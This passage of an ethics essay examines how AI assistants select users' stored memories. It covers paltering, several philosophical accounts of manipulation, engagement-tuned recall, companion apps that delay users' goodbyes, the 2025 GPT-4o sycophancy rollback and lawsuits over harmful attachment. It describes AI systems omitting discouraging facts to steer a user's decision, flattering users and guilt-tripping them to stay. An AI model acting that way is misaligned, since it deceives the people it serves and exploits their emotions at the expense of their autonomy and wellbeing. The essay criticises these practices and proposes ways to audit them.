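| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The misleading truth worked about as well as the lie, and sellers judged it almost as harshly. None of the differences between those two rows was statistically significant.

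People who palter tend to judge themselves more kindly than their targets do. In a later experiment, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues think that palterers focus on the truth of their words, while their targets focus on the false impression. A company that defended its assistant by pointing out that every memory was true would be judging it the way palterers judge themselves.

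Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors. Researchers have questioned the data in other papers of hers, and she denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a web page where co-authors report who collected the data. Three of the other four say there that the only data Gino helped collect was a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The experiments above therefore probably don't depend on Gino's data.

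The land sellers had no other way to learn the buyer's plan, but the job seeker lived through every interview, and a low mood may bring the rejections to mind first anyway. Leaving out last week's rejection would hardly mislead the job seeker. An omission is more likely to mislead when it involves something people forget, such as how many months a job search took, or when the user has come to rely on the assistant as their record.

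A company could also repeat the argument that no way of choosing memories is neutral. Defenders of "nudges" (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to improve what people choose) similarly point out that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

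### Three versions of the interview case

In each of these versions, the assistant knows that the user has had two offers and three rejections. It mentions only true memories, and its designer wants the user to feel better.

In the open counterexample, the user writes "I always fail," and the assistant replies that the user has told it about two interviews that led to offers.

In the silent ranking, the designer gives happy memories a bonus whenever the user seems low, but tells no one about it. Over six months, the user hears about the offers, a talk that people praised and many smaller successes, but never about a rejection.

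In one example, a user who is miserable in their job asks for advice about resigning tomorrow and adds that nobody else would ever hire them. The assistant mentions two job offers stored in its memory. It leaves out a note that the user's last job search took nine months and used up their savings, because the note is discouraging. The user resigns.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

One way to define manipulation is by how much thinking the influence allows. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity ...". In *Defining Manipulation*, a chapter of the 2025 book, Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

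Giving people facts usually passes this test, but Sunstein allows for exceptions. Mandatory labels on genetically modified food would be true, but opponents could plausibly call them manipulative because they focus attention on one feature and may cause needless alarm. Similarly, an official could warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple, without adding that it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.

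The main difficulty with the 2015 definition is the word "sufficiently". The definition needs it to exclude a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, but someone then has to decide how much reflection is enough, and reasonable people could disagree about a reminder that takes two seconds to read. Sunstein accepts this vagueness and doubts that any single definition can cover every case.

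The philosopher Moti Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass or damage a person's reasoning. Gorin defines it as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". By this definition, the fault is in how the influencer chooses what to offer, and the other person may reason well from it. For example, after six months of the silent ranking, the job seeker might conclude that they usually do well at interviews. That would be a sensible inference from the memories they saw, but the assistant chose an unrepresentative sample.

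Gorin's definition depends on which reasons count, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for all such accounts. A rejection is a reason to expect the next interview could go badly. But a happy memory would comfort the user, which is a practical reason to think about it, whether or not it tells them anything about their chances. If comfort counts, a designer could say that the silent ranking tracks the user's reasons very well.

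In Noggle's own account, from 1996, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and emotions should suit the situation. Because these ideals cover attention, an influencer could manipulate someone without giving them any false beliefs, by making them dwell on something minor.

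Anne Barnhill, another philosopher, builds on this account but adds that falling short must usually be against the person's interests, or probably be against them in the case at hand. Sunstein objects that a salesperson can manipulate you into buying a car that you end up enjoying.

Accounts like Noggle's and Barnhill's have trouble explaining why pressure can be manipulative. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone seems manipulative, but the parent may not have acquired any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle replied in 2025 that people who give in to such pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. For memories, it matters more who sets the ideals. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own ideals, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant account of that type. Under this version, a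 designer who sincerely believed that people should think only about their successes would not be manipulating anyone by showing them only those memories. Some philosophers avoid this result by asking whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, whatever the influencer believes.

A third group of scholars thinks manipulation depends on the influence being hidden. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define it as influence that the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they describe the online form as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. They think the deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions that are really their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply that researchers would have to test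 whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also argues that manipulation can be done openly. In an example of Barnhill's, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In one of Gorin's, a worker openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink, to beat them to a promotion. Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. A patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, but the nurse isn't manipulating them.

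Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reason for it. Klenk later renamed this "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan carefully. On this account, influence isn't manipulative if the influencer chose the content because it would reveal reasons to the person.

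Klenk's account may cover too much. Someone who dresses up for a first date picks the clothes for their effect, and someone who tells a joke to cheer up a friend isn't trying to reveal reasons either. Klenk could accept that these are harmless cases of manipulation, but then calling something manipulation would no longer be much of a criticism.

### What the accounts imply for the three versions

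None of these scholars discusses the interview case, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions.

| Account | Open counterexample | Silent ranking | Omitted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Only if it aims to influence choices | Yes |
| Deliberately not tracking reasons (Gorin) | No | Yes, unless comfort counts as a reason | Yes |
| Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | No | Yes, if it aims to do more than correct a bias | Yes |
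| Faulty states that are against the person's interests (Barnhill) | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Hidden influence that exploits weaknesses (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it affects decisions | Yes |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | No, if the assistant chose the offers as evidence | Yes | Yes |

Even if an assistant manipulates a user by showing them only true memories, it may not have acted wrongly. Sunstein thinks a manipulative act can be good, for instance when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. Many philosophers treat manipulation as wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it, but Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that it is even typically bad.

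The open counterexample passes because the user can see the memory, check it and argue with it, and because it moves the user from a false belief towards the truth. Klenk's account also depends on why the assistant chose the memory, which nobody could tell from reading the reply. If the assistant mentioned the offers only because they were the most cheerful memory it had stored, and would just as readily have mentioned a dinner with a friend, the same sentence would count as manipulation.

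Leaving out the note about the search is manipulative under every account, for different reasons. The user doesn't get a fair chance to weigh the costs of quitting, and feels more hopeful than the facts justify. They can't see that the assistant passed over a note, and quitting without savings is probably against their interests. The assistant left the note out because it was discouraging, even though it was one of the best reasons to wait.

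The accounts disagree about the silent ranking partly because some cover only influence on choices. Sunstein says that taking someone to lunch to lift their mood isn't manipulation if you aren't trying to affect what they choose. If the designer wants only to cheer users up, the ranking seems not to be manipulation either. But the ranking goes on much longer than a lunch. After six months of hearing about their successes, the job seeker may well apply for different jobs or prepare less for interviews. A designer who expects that can't easily claim to be trying to change only users' moods.

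The size of the bonus matters on Noggle's account. A designer who adds just enough to cancel the pull of a low mood and of similarity search is trying to bring the user's attention closer to what it should be, but one who adds enough to remove the rejections altogether is trying to replace one distortion with another. Barnhill's account is harder to use here, because a flattering view of the user's record could help them keep applying or lead them to stop preparing.

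Susser and colleagues object mainly that nobody told the user. If the company announced the bonus, their objection would weaken (a later section covers whether disclosure is enough), but Klenk's would not, because the assistant would still be choosing memories for their pleasantness. Both objections seem to apply to a 2012 Facebook experiment, which Sunstein uses to open the 2025 book. For a week, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people so that some saw fewer posts with positive words and others saw fewer with negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer themselves, and the same happened with negative posts. Facebook did this without inventing any posts. The words people post are only indirect evidence of how they feel, but the experiment still caused widespread alarm.

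All this assumes that a designer chose the rule. A language model might also mention only the offers out of habit. Sunstein thinks manipulation requires someone who intends it, and Gorin's definition requires the failure to be deliberate, so an unplanned habit would probably not count under either. Klenk's account could still apply, because the model may comfort people regardless of whether doing so reveals reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another possibility, tracing the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. That seems reasonable when a company knows about the habit and does nothing.

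### Is a counterexample just an argument?

A defender of the practice could say that choosing a memory that contradicts a false generalisation is ordinary argument, because the memory is evidence. One offer refutes "I always fail", whatever else happened, so the assistant can leave out the rejections without hiding anything relevant to that claim.

This is a good reply, and it explains why the open counterexample passes under every account. But it justifies bringing up a memory only to answer a claim that the memory refutes. Suppose the user had written "I usually fail", which is true because they have failed three interviews out of five. If the assistant mentioned only the two offers, it would make a true claim look false. Many people who write "always" also mean something closer to "usually", or "I'm bad at this." The assistant can say "two of the five interviews you've told me about led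 to offers", which refutes "always" without suggesting that the user usually succeeds.

The reply also fails for memories that don't bear on the claim, such as the dinner with a friend. An assistant that mentions the dinner is offering comfort, and would need to justify mentioning it on those grounds.

Less obviously, the reminders in the silent ranking could mislead the user when taken together, even if each one was a fair answer to something gloomy the user had just said. How much the user can learn from a memory depends on how the assistant picked it. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that 80% or 40% of their experiences at work have been good. If the assistant picked memories at random from a large store, a good one would be twice as likely in the first case as in the second. After three good ones in a row, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favor of 80%, so the user should be about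 89% confident in that figure.

But if the assistant always picks good memories, the user would see three in a row in both cases, so their confidence should stay at 50%. A user who doesn't know the rule could easily mistake the memories for a random sample. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people also have their own memories. Still, a hidden rule can make true evidence misleading, even for someone who reasons correctly from what they know.

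The omitted search is the hardest case for the defender because the two offers do answer what the user said. The assistant used them to refute a false generalisation, "Nobody else would ever hire me." But the user was also deciding whether to resign the next day, and the offers told them very little about how long they would be out of work. A lawyer may present only one side because everyone in court knows whose side the lawyer is on, and an opponent will present the other. The user had asked the assistant for advice, and nobody else was there to mention the nine-month search.

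Misleading someone also seems worse when they have asked about the subject. In another experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 255 people imagined selling a car with engine trouble and giving a true but misleading answer about how well it ran. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own ethics at 2.7 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.4 if the buyer had asked only about dents. The user in the omitted search didn't ask how long their last job search took, but they did ask for advice about resigning, and anyone advising them honestly would have mentioned the length of that search. The assistant could have mentioned both the offers and the nine months, and the user would still have been free to resign.

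## How does this differ from recall tuned to keep people using the product?

A rule for cheering up discouraged users and a rule for keeping them talking can select the same memories. The difference is easier to see once the user feels better or wants to leave, because they no longer need comforting but the company may still gain from more conversation.

### How engagement-optimised recall would work

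A company could build engagement-optimised recall by collecting past conversations in which its assistant brought up a memory, and recording whether the user sent another message or came back the next day. It would then train a model on those records to predict how likely the user is to continue or return if the assistant mentions a particular stored memory. The assistant would mention the memories that score highest.

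The table gives invented chances for the job seeker's five memories, next to their scores under the earlier formula with a strong mood correction (λ = 0.5).

| Memory | Chance that the user continues or returns | Score with strong mood correction |
|---|---|---|
| C: job offer | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| D: praised talk | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| A: rejection | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| B: rejection | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| E: dinner with a friend | 0.30 | 0.41 |

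Both rules select the job offer and the praised talk, and they rank all five memories in the same order, so someone who saw the complete ranking couldn't tell what the designer was trying to do. But the dinner comes last for different reasons. Its weak connection to interviews lowers its score under the mood correction. Its chance of keeping the user might be low because people reminded of a friend sometimes close the app and call that friend.

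A more careful design would compare the chance that a user continues after each memory with the chance if the assistant mentions no memory. If 40% of users would continue anyway, mentioning the job offer raises that share by 30 percentage points and mentioning the dinner lowers it by 10. An assistant built this way would sometimes say nothing about the past, so silence alone isn't a sign of good intentions.

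### Tests that an outsider could run

Suppose the user replies, "Thanks, I feel better. I'm going to bed." The strength of their low mood is now about zero, so the formula no longer favours happy memories. An assistant that brings up memories only to lift a low mood can say good night. An assistant whose recall is tuned to keep people using the product might instead reply, "Before you go, do you remember what people said about your talk?", because the company is about to lose the user's attention.

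An outsider could test for this difference without seeing the company's code. They would create accounts with identical stored memories and write as a user whose mood improves. They would then say goodbye on some accounts, keep chatting on others, and count how often the assistant brought up a memory. If it did so more often after a goodbye, that would suggest its recall was tuned to delay the user's departure.

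A similar test would check what the assistant does after the user recovers. The test user starts out miserable, then says they feel fine and asks for help with a spreadsheet. An assistant tuned to lift their mood should now bring up happy memories less often, while one tuned to keep them talking would go on mentioning successes for as long as that worked.

The most revealing test might use a painful memory, such as an unresolved quarrel with the user's brother. The tester could add a note about the quarrel and have the test user write long replies whenever it came up. If the predicted chance of the user continuing rose to 0.80, the quarrel would top the engagement ranking, but a strong mood correction would push it down whenever the user was low. This test works only if the system learns from individual users, because one person's long replies might not affect a system that learns from averages.

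The tester would need many conversations, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose one assistant brought up a memory at 10% of goodbyes and another at 20%. With 200 goodbyes for each, the tester would find a statistically significant difference about four times out of five.

Passing these tests would be weaker evidence than failing them. A company that wanted people to return next month might not pester them to stay, because that could put them off. It might also avoid bringing up painful memories if users came back more often after pleasant conversations. Its assistant could then behave much like one designed to help, at least in short tests.

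### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Nobody seems to have run these tests on an assistant's choice of memories, but researchers have tested how companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six of these apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to such goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to delay the user's exit.

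Five of the apps did this in 37.4% of their replies overall. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on well-being and never did it. Profit from longer chats doesn't neatly explain these differences. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but PolyBuzz had the highest rate of the five and Chai had the lowest.

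The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
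|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Objects that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" increased the number of messages more than 14-fold. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote more after a neutral goodbye. The promise kept people for about 80 seconds and three messages, and they more or less had to reply to find out what the one thing was.

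Curiosity helped explain the effect of "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment wasn't why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had written back, people said again that they wanted to leave. A company would be badly wrong to count every extra message as a sign of satisfaction.

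"One more thing" is the most worrying of these replies for an assistant with memory. The assistant could use stored memories to write an almost endless number of personal versions, such as "Before you go, I was thinking about something you told me in March." The generic version also did not make people significantly more likely to say they would stop using the app, so training a system to retain users would be unlikely to remove it. How well a personal version would work is unknown, because none of the experiments used people's memories.

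Even if an assistant clearly responds badly when a user says goodbye, that wouldn't prove the company intended it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies they studied came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of training.

### How an assistant can learn to please without anyone planning it

A well-documented example of such a side effect occurred in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing their negative emotions. The company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

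OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, then making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

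OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its checks, partly because users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the trial results and later called that the wrong decision.

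None of this shows that OpenAI was choosing memories to keep people talking. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer, not that they stayed longer or came back. But the episode suggests how a recall rule could move towards keeping people talking. If users reward replies that mention their successes, training could make those replies more common even when the successes are irrelevant. If other users reward an assistant for agreeing that life is hopeless, training could favour memories of rejection instead. A designer who wants to help both groups could still end up with an assistant that gives them whatever they rate highly.

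### The Austin Gordon lawsuit

A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that memory helped create a harmful attachment. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in late 2025 after long and intimate conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in January 2026. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* quotes the complaint as saying that the model's memory used information from earlier conversations "in order to create deeper intimacy". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI didn't tell users what had changed or how it might affect ChatGPT's answers.

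According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT presented death as peaceful and turned Gordon's favourite childhood book into a "suicide lullaby". The reports don't establish whether the book came from stored memory or from the conversation. Either way, a rule based only on valence would probably have rated a favourite childhood book very highly.

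OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world support.

The allegations include no direct evidence that OpenAI ranked memories by how well they retained users. The timing also makes memory's possible role less clear. Courthouse News reports the mother's claim that Gordon became emotionally dependent on the chatbot in late 2024. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, another lawsuit alleges that OpenAI built persistent memory into ChatGPT to maximise engagement, but it refers to a memory feature introduced in April 2025. That feature could have deepened Gordon's dependence but can't have started it. ChatGPT did have a simpler form of memory before then.

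No court seems to have ruled on Gray's allegations yet. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026) grouped the case with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, the state's Judicial Council then placed the group in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported on 18 October that lawyers expected four new cases to join the group. Eight states had also just sued OpenAI separately, alleging among other things that it used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency.

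If the cases continue, internal documents might show what a company measured when it designed its memory feature and what it did when helping users conflicted with keeping them, neither of which outside tests can reveal.

### Does a commercial benefit taint a helpful reminder?

Reminding a user of a happy memory can help them and also bring them back to the product, and a company may want both. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. Kant thought this honesty had no moral worth, but the customers still pay a fair price. Similarly, the job seeker who is reminded of the two offers gets the same evidence against "I always fail", whatever the company earns from it. It would be strange to object to a useful reminder merely because the user liked it enough to return.

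The comparison with the shopkeeper has a weakness, because a customer can check the price in another shop but a user can't see which memories the assistant passed over. Users have to trust the company with that choice, so its motive matters more. On Klenk's account of manipulation, a company that chose which memories to offer only to bring the user back would be manipulating them even if the reminder happened to help.

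Return visits are also a poor measure of help. Someone may come back because the last reminder worked or because they feel just as bad as before, and usage could fall because the assistant has helped people recover. A company that wants to know whether its reminders help could ask users a week later whether they were glad to have had them.

Even a small commercial motive can change which memory the assistant picks. Suppose the job offer would help the user by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dinner with a friend would help slightly more, by 0.65. A company that cared only about helping would choose the dinner. Now suppose it gives a weight *w* to the chance that the user continues or returns:

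score = (1 − *w*) × help + *w* × chance of continuing or returning

With the table's chances of 0.70 for the offer and 0.30 for the dinner, the offer ranks above the dinner once *w* exceeds about 0.11. With *w* just above that, the company could truthfully say that it gave nearly 90% of the weight to the user's good.

The user loses very little in that one choice, since the offer helps almost as much. But whenever two memories would help about equally, the same weight would favour the one that kept the user in the app. Over a year of bad evenings, the assistant might mention the offers dozens of times and never remind the job seeker to call the friend.

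## Can consent and disclosure make it legitimate?

A user's agreement can make it legitimate for an assistant to bring up happy memories on bad days, provided the user knew roughly what they were agreeing to and can still refuse on the day. Telling users about the practice does less to justify it, because they can be informed without agreeing. A job seeker who learns that the assistant favours happy memories, but can't turn this off, hasn't agreed to anything.

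### From terms of service to a chosen collection

Accepting a company's terms of service is the weakest form of consent, because few people read them and refusing means giving up the product. Facebook relied on this kind of consent for the 2012 experiment described earlier, in which it showed some users fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones.

Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who published the results in 2014, found very small effects. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest change was one word in a thousand, or about 0.02 standard deviations.

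The three researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Critics replied that informed consent means telling people what a study involves and letting them decline, and that Facebook had done neither. Forbes reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. The journal, PNAS, published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. However, it noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people.

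Facebook already filtered everyone's feed, as its defenders pointed out, but people who accept filtering in general haven't agreed to an experiment on whether filtering can make them sadder. The tiny effects are also a weak defence, since Facebook ran the experiment without knowing how large they would be. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, studied the same question by observing a random sample of Twitter users. Observation gives weaker evidence of cause and effect, but the study didn't have to make anyone's feed worse.

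A general memory switch is a slightly stronger form of consent, because a user can refuse memory and keep the assistant. Much depends on the default setting. When OpenAI extended memory to free users, it turned the feature on automatically except in the EU, according to Ireri, who thinks this falls well short of meaningful consent. Google also turns on Gemini's memory of past chats by default. That memory stays on even if the user answers "Not now" when Gemini offers its wider set of personal features, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Google is more cautious with email and photos, and users must choose to connect those apps, according to *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026).

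Even a user who deliberately turns memory on has agreed only to let the assistant remember things about them, probably so they don't have to explain their job or their diet again. It would be a stretch to read that as permission to use those memories to change their mood.

With a specific setting, the assistant would ask for that permission directly. The setting would state the aim (to make the user feel better), how often the assistant will bring up memories, how one-sided the selection will be, and which topics the assistant must leave alone. None of the four big companies describes such a setting, so a draft of one appears later in this section.

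Consent is strongest when the user has put together a collection of memories for bad days. Therapists have long used a version of this with suicidal patients. The Military Suicide Research Consortium describes a therapist and patient making a "hope box" of photos and other items that remind the patient that their life is worth living. The patient knows what is in the box and why, and decides when to open it.

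*A Virtual Hope Box* (Bush, Smolenski and colleagues, 2017) tested a phone app based on this idea. The 118 participants were US veterans in mental health treatment who had recently expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned 58 to use the app and gave the other 60 printed materials about coping with such thoughts. After 3 and 12 weeks, the app's users reported a much greater ability to cope with unpleasant emotions and thoughts, according to the VA Office of Research & Development. But the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *The Virtual Hope Box* notes that the app was no better than the printed materials at reducing suicidal thoughts or increasing people's reasons for living.

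The trial supports the modest claim that a collection of this kind can help people feel more able to get through a bad spell. It can't show how much the memories contributed, because veterans also used the app for relaxation and distraction. They also knew whether they had the app or the leaflets, which could have affected what they reported. *The Virtual Hope Box mobile application*, a review by Gerner, Tucker and colleagues (2024), found no other randomised trial of the app. It also reports that few veterans and clinicians had taken the app up, which means many people who might benefit from a collection will never make one.

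### Agreeing to a selection from notes you didn't write

A user who agrees to a mood setting also agrees to let the assistant choose from its stored memories, and they may have little idea what those memories contain. The best evidence on this is *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, the study mentioned earlier, which examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 65 of the 80 people who donated their data. The researchers searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%.

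The other 96% shows that people rarely decided item by item what ChatGPT saved. It doesn't show that ChatGPT saved those entries against anyone's wishes, since some users may have known that it took notes and been glad of it. The keyword search could also have missed requests in unusual words. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a much larger group, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still classed over 95% of 7,051 memory updates as automatic. Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory. The background process that OpenAI upgraded in June 2026 doesn't rely on explicit requests, so users probably decide even less of what it keeps.

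Some of these notes would surprise the people they describe. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 52% of the entries included something psychological, such as a desire, belief or feeling. One example recorded that the user feared failure, especially in major career decisions. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to treat passing symptoms as lasting traits. If it did the same with moods, it could treat a fortnight of low mood as a permanent trait of the user.

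The job seeker might agree to hear about "good memories" while picturing the two job offers, but the software might instead have stored "finds interviews hard" and a note about an offer they regret turning down. Only about 7% of the entries in the ChatGPT study recorded an emotion, so software would usually have to guess whether an event was a happy one, and the user would be agreeing to those guesses too.

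People sometimes agree to let someone choose from things they haven't seen, as when they ask a sister to pick photos for a birthday party. But she was there when most of the pictures were taken, and they can look through her choices first. An assistant could also show the user the memories it proposes to use and let them remove some. This would make a specific setting more like a hope box, with much less work for the user than building one from nothing.

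### Does telling people spoil the effect?

A company might object that a reminder stops working once the user knows its purpose. The best evidence on this concerns defaults, a type of "nudge" in which an option takes effect unless a person changes it. In Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues' *Warning* (2015), people filled in a practice advance directive, a record of which medical treatments someone wants if they become too ill to say. Half received a form with answers already ticked in favour of comfort, and the other half received one with answers ticked in favour of prolonging life.

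Some participants learned about the ticked answers before they chose, and the rest learned afterwards. Everyone then filled in a blank form. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
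| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, choosing again on a blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still had more than half its effect on people who knew about it. This remaining effect was statistically significant on average across the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment for which it was significant. The participants were highly educated volunteers making hypothetical decisions. Later experiments on defaults have mostly found similar results. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported in 2018 that a default donation to climate protection affected people who learned about its purpose or likely influence about as much as people who didn't.

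All of this concerns choices, and moods may work differently. A default can still work after people are told about it, because changing it takes effort or because it has already affected how they think about the options. A happy memory could help less if the user thinks "it's only saying that because I'm sad." Disclosure could also make the memory help more, because most people expect pleasant memories to help. The MoodAdaptor trial slightly supports openness. Participants could see that the software asked about their mood and then showed them a memory, and happy memories still lifted low moods a little. But nobody had told them the rule for choosing the memories.

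Konrad and colleagues wanted future prompts to work "subtly", which is compatible with consent up to a point. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know which pill they are taking, and a user could agree in advance to reminders that they won't notice. The user would need a fuller explanation beforehand and a record they could read later. This argument does not justify making reminders subtle because users would object if they noticed them.

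Loewenstein and colleagues treat the surviving effect as good news because a government or company could be open about a nudge without making it ineffective. This is less reassuring for users. If people who know about a default still follow it, then a user who knows that an assistant favours happy memories may still end up with too rosy a view of their record. A warning is of little use unless people can also tell how far to correct for the bias, and a job seeker who reads "We favour positive memories" can't tell from it whether there are three rejections or thirty.

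### Once in the settings, or beside every memory?

A description in the settings lets people read about the rule before it affects them, usually when they are calm, but they may then forget it. Someone who turned the feature on in March could easily mistake a reminder in November for a spontaneous remark or a fair sample of their past.

A note beside each memory deals with both problems. It might read, "You asked for good memories on bad days, so I picked this one. I also have notes on three rejections." The job seeker can see why the assistant mentioned the offer and what it left out, and can tell it if it has misread them. The number of rejections matters more than the reason for the choice, because the job seeker can use it to correct the assistant.

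The note has drawbacks. In the study of couples before the bar exam, people tended to be in a lower mood when they noticed their partner's support, and this note makes the support obvious. The user also learns that software has judged them to be having a bad day, which is unpleasant if they weren't. People who have seen the note many times may start to skim it, as they do cookie banners.

Explaining why a memory was chosen is also technically difficult. ChatGPT's list of sources lets users mark each one as relevant or not, and Woodward writes that Gemini will try to explain which information it used. But a list of what went into a reply doesn't explain why it was chosen, and a language model asked for the reason may give a plausible but wrong one. The software that applies the rule for choosing memories should therefore write the disclosure note. If the model mentions a success simply because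 it tends to, there is no rule to report, and the assistant can honestly add only what else is in its notes.

It seems best to include a full description in the settings and a short note each time the assistant brings up one of these memories. If the notes annoy people, the assistant could shorten them to a small label that opens the explanation. Users who have chosen every memory themselves need the note least, because they already know the collection is one-sided.

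### What people can already block

Existing controls mostly let people stop particular memories from resurfacing. Photo apps have had these controls the longest, for reasons that apply equally to assistants. Google mentions breakups and losses, and says transgender users in particular told it that old photos could be painful. Google Photos lets people hide specific dates, people and pets. According to Android Central's *How to remove people and pets from Memories in Google Photos*, "Show less" removes pictures of someone alone but may leave them in group photos, while "Blocked" keeps them out of Memories entirely.

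Assistants now have something similar. According to Hindustan Times, Google says Gemini users can keep personalisation on and block specific information from resurfacing. ChatGPT's memory summary has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", and OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an instruction ChatGPT should follow. OpenAI promises only that the option "reduces future references", and it doesn't delete the original chat.

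A block is harder to apply to text than to photos. Software can recognise a face in most pictures, but text may refer to Stan as "my ex" or "the person I went to Lisbon with", or leave him unnamed as the reason someone moved house. A user who blocks memories of a divorce might still hear about the garden they planted with their former husband.

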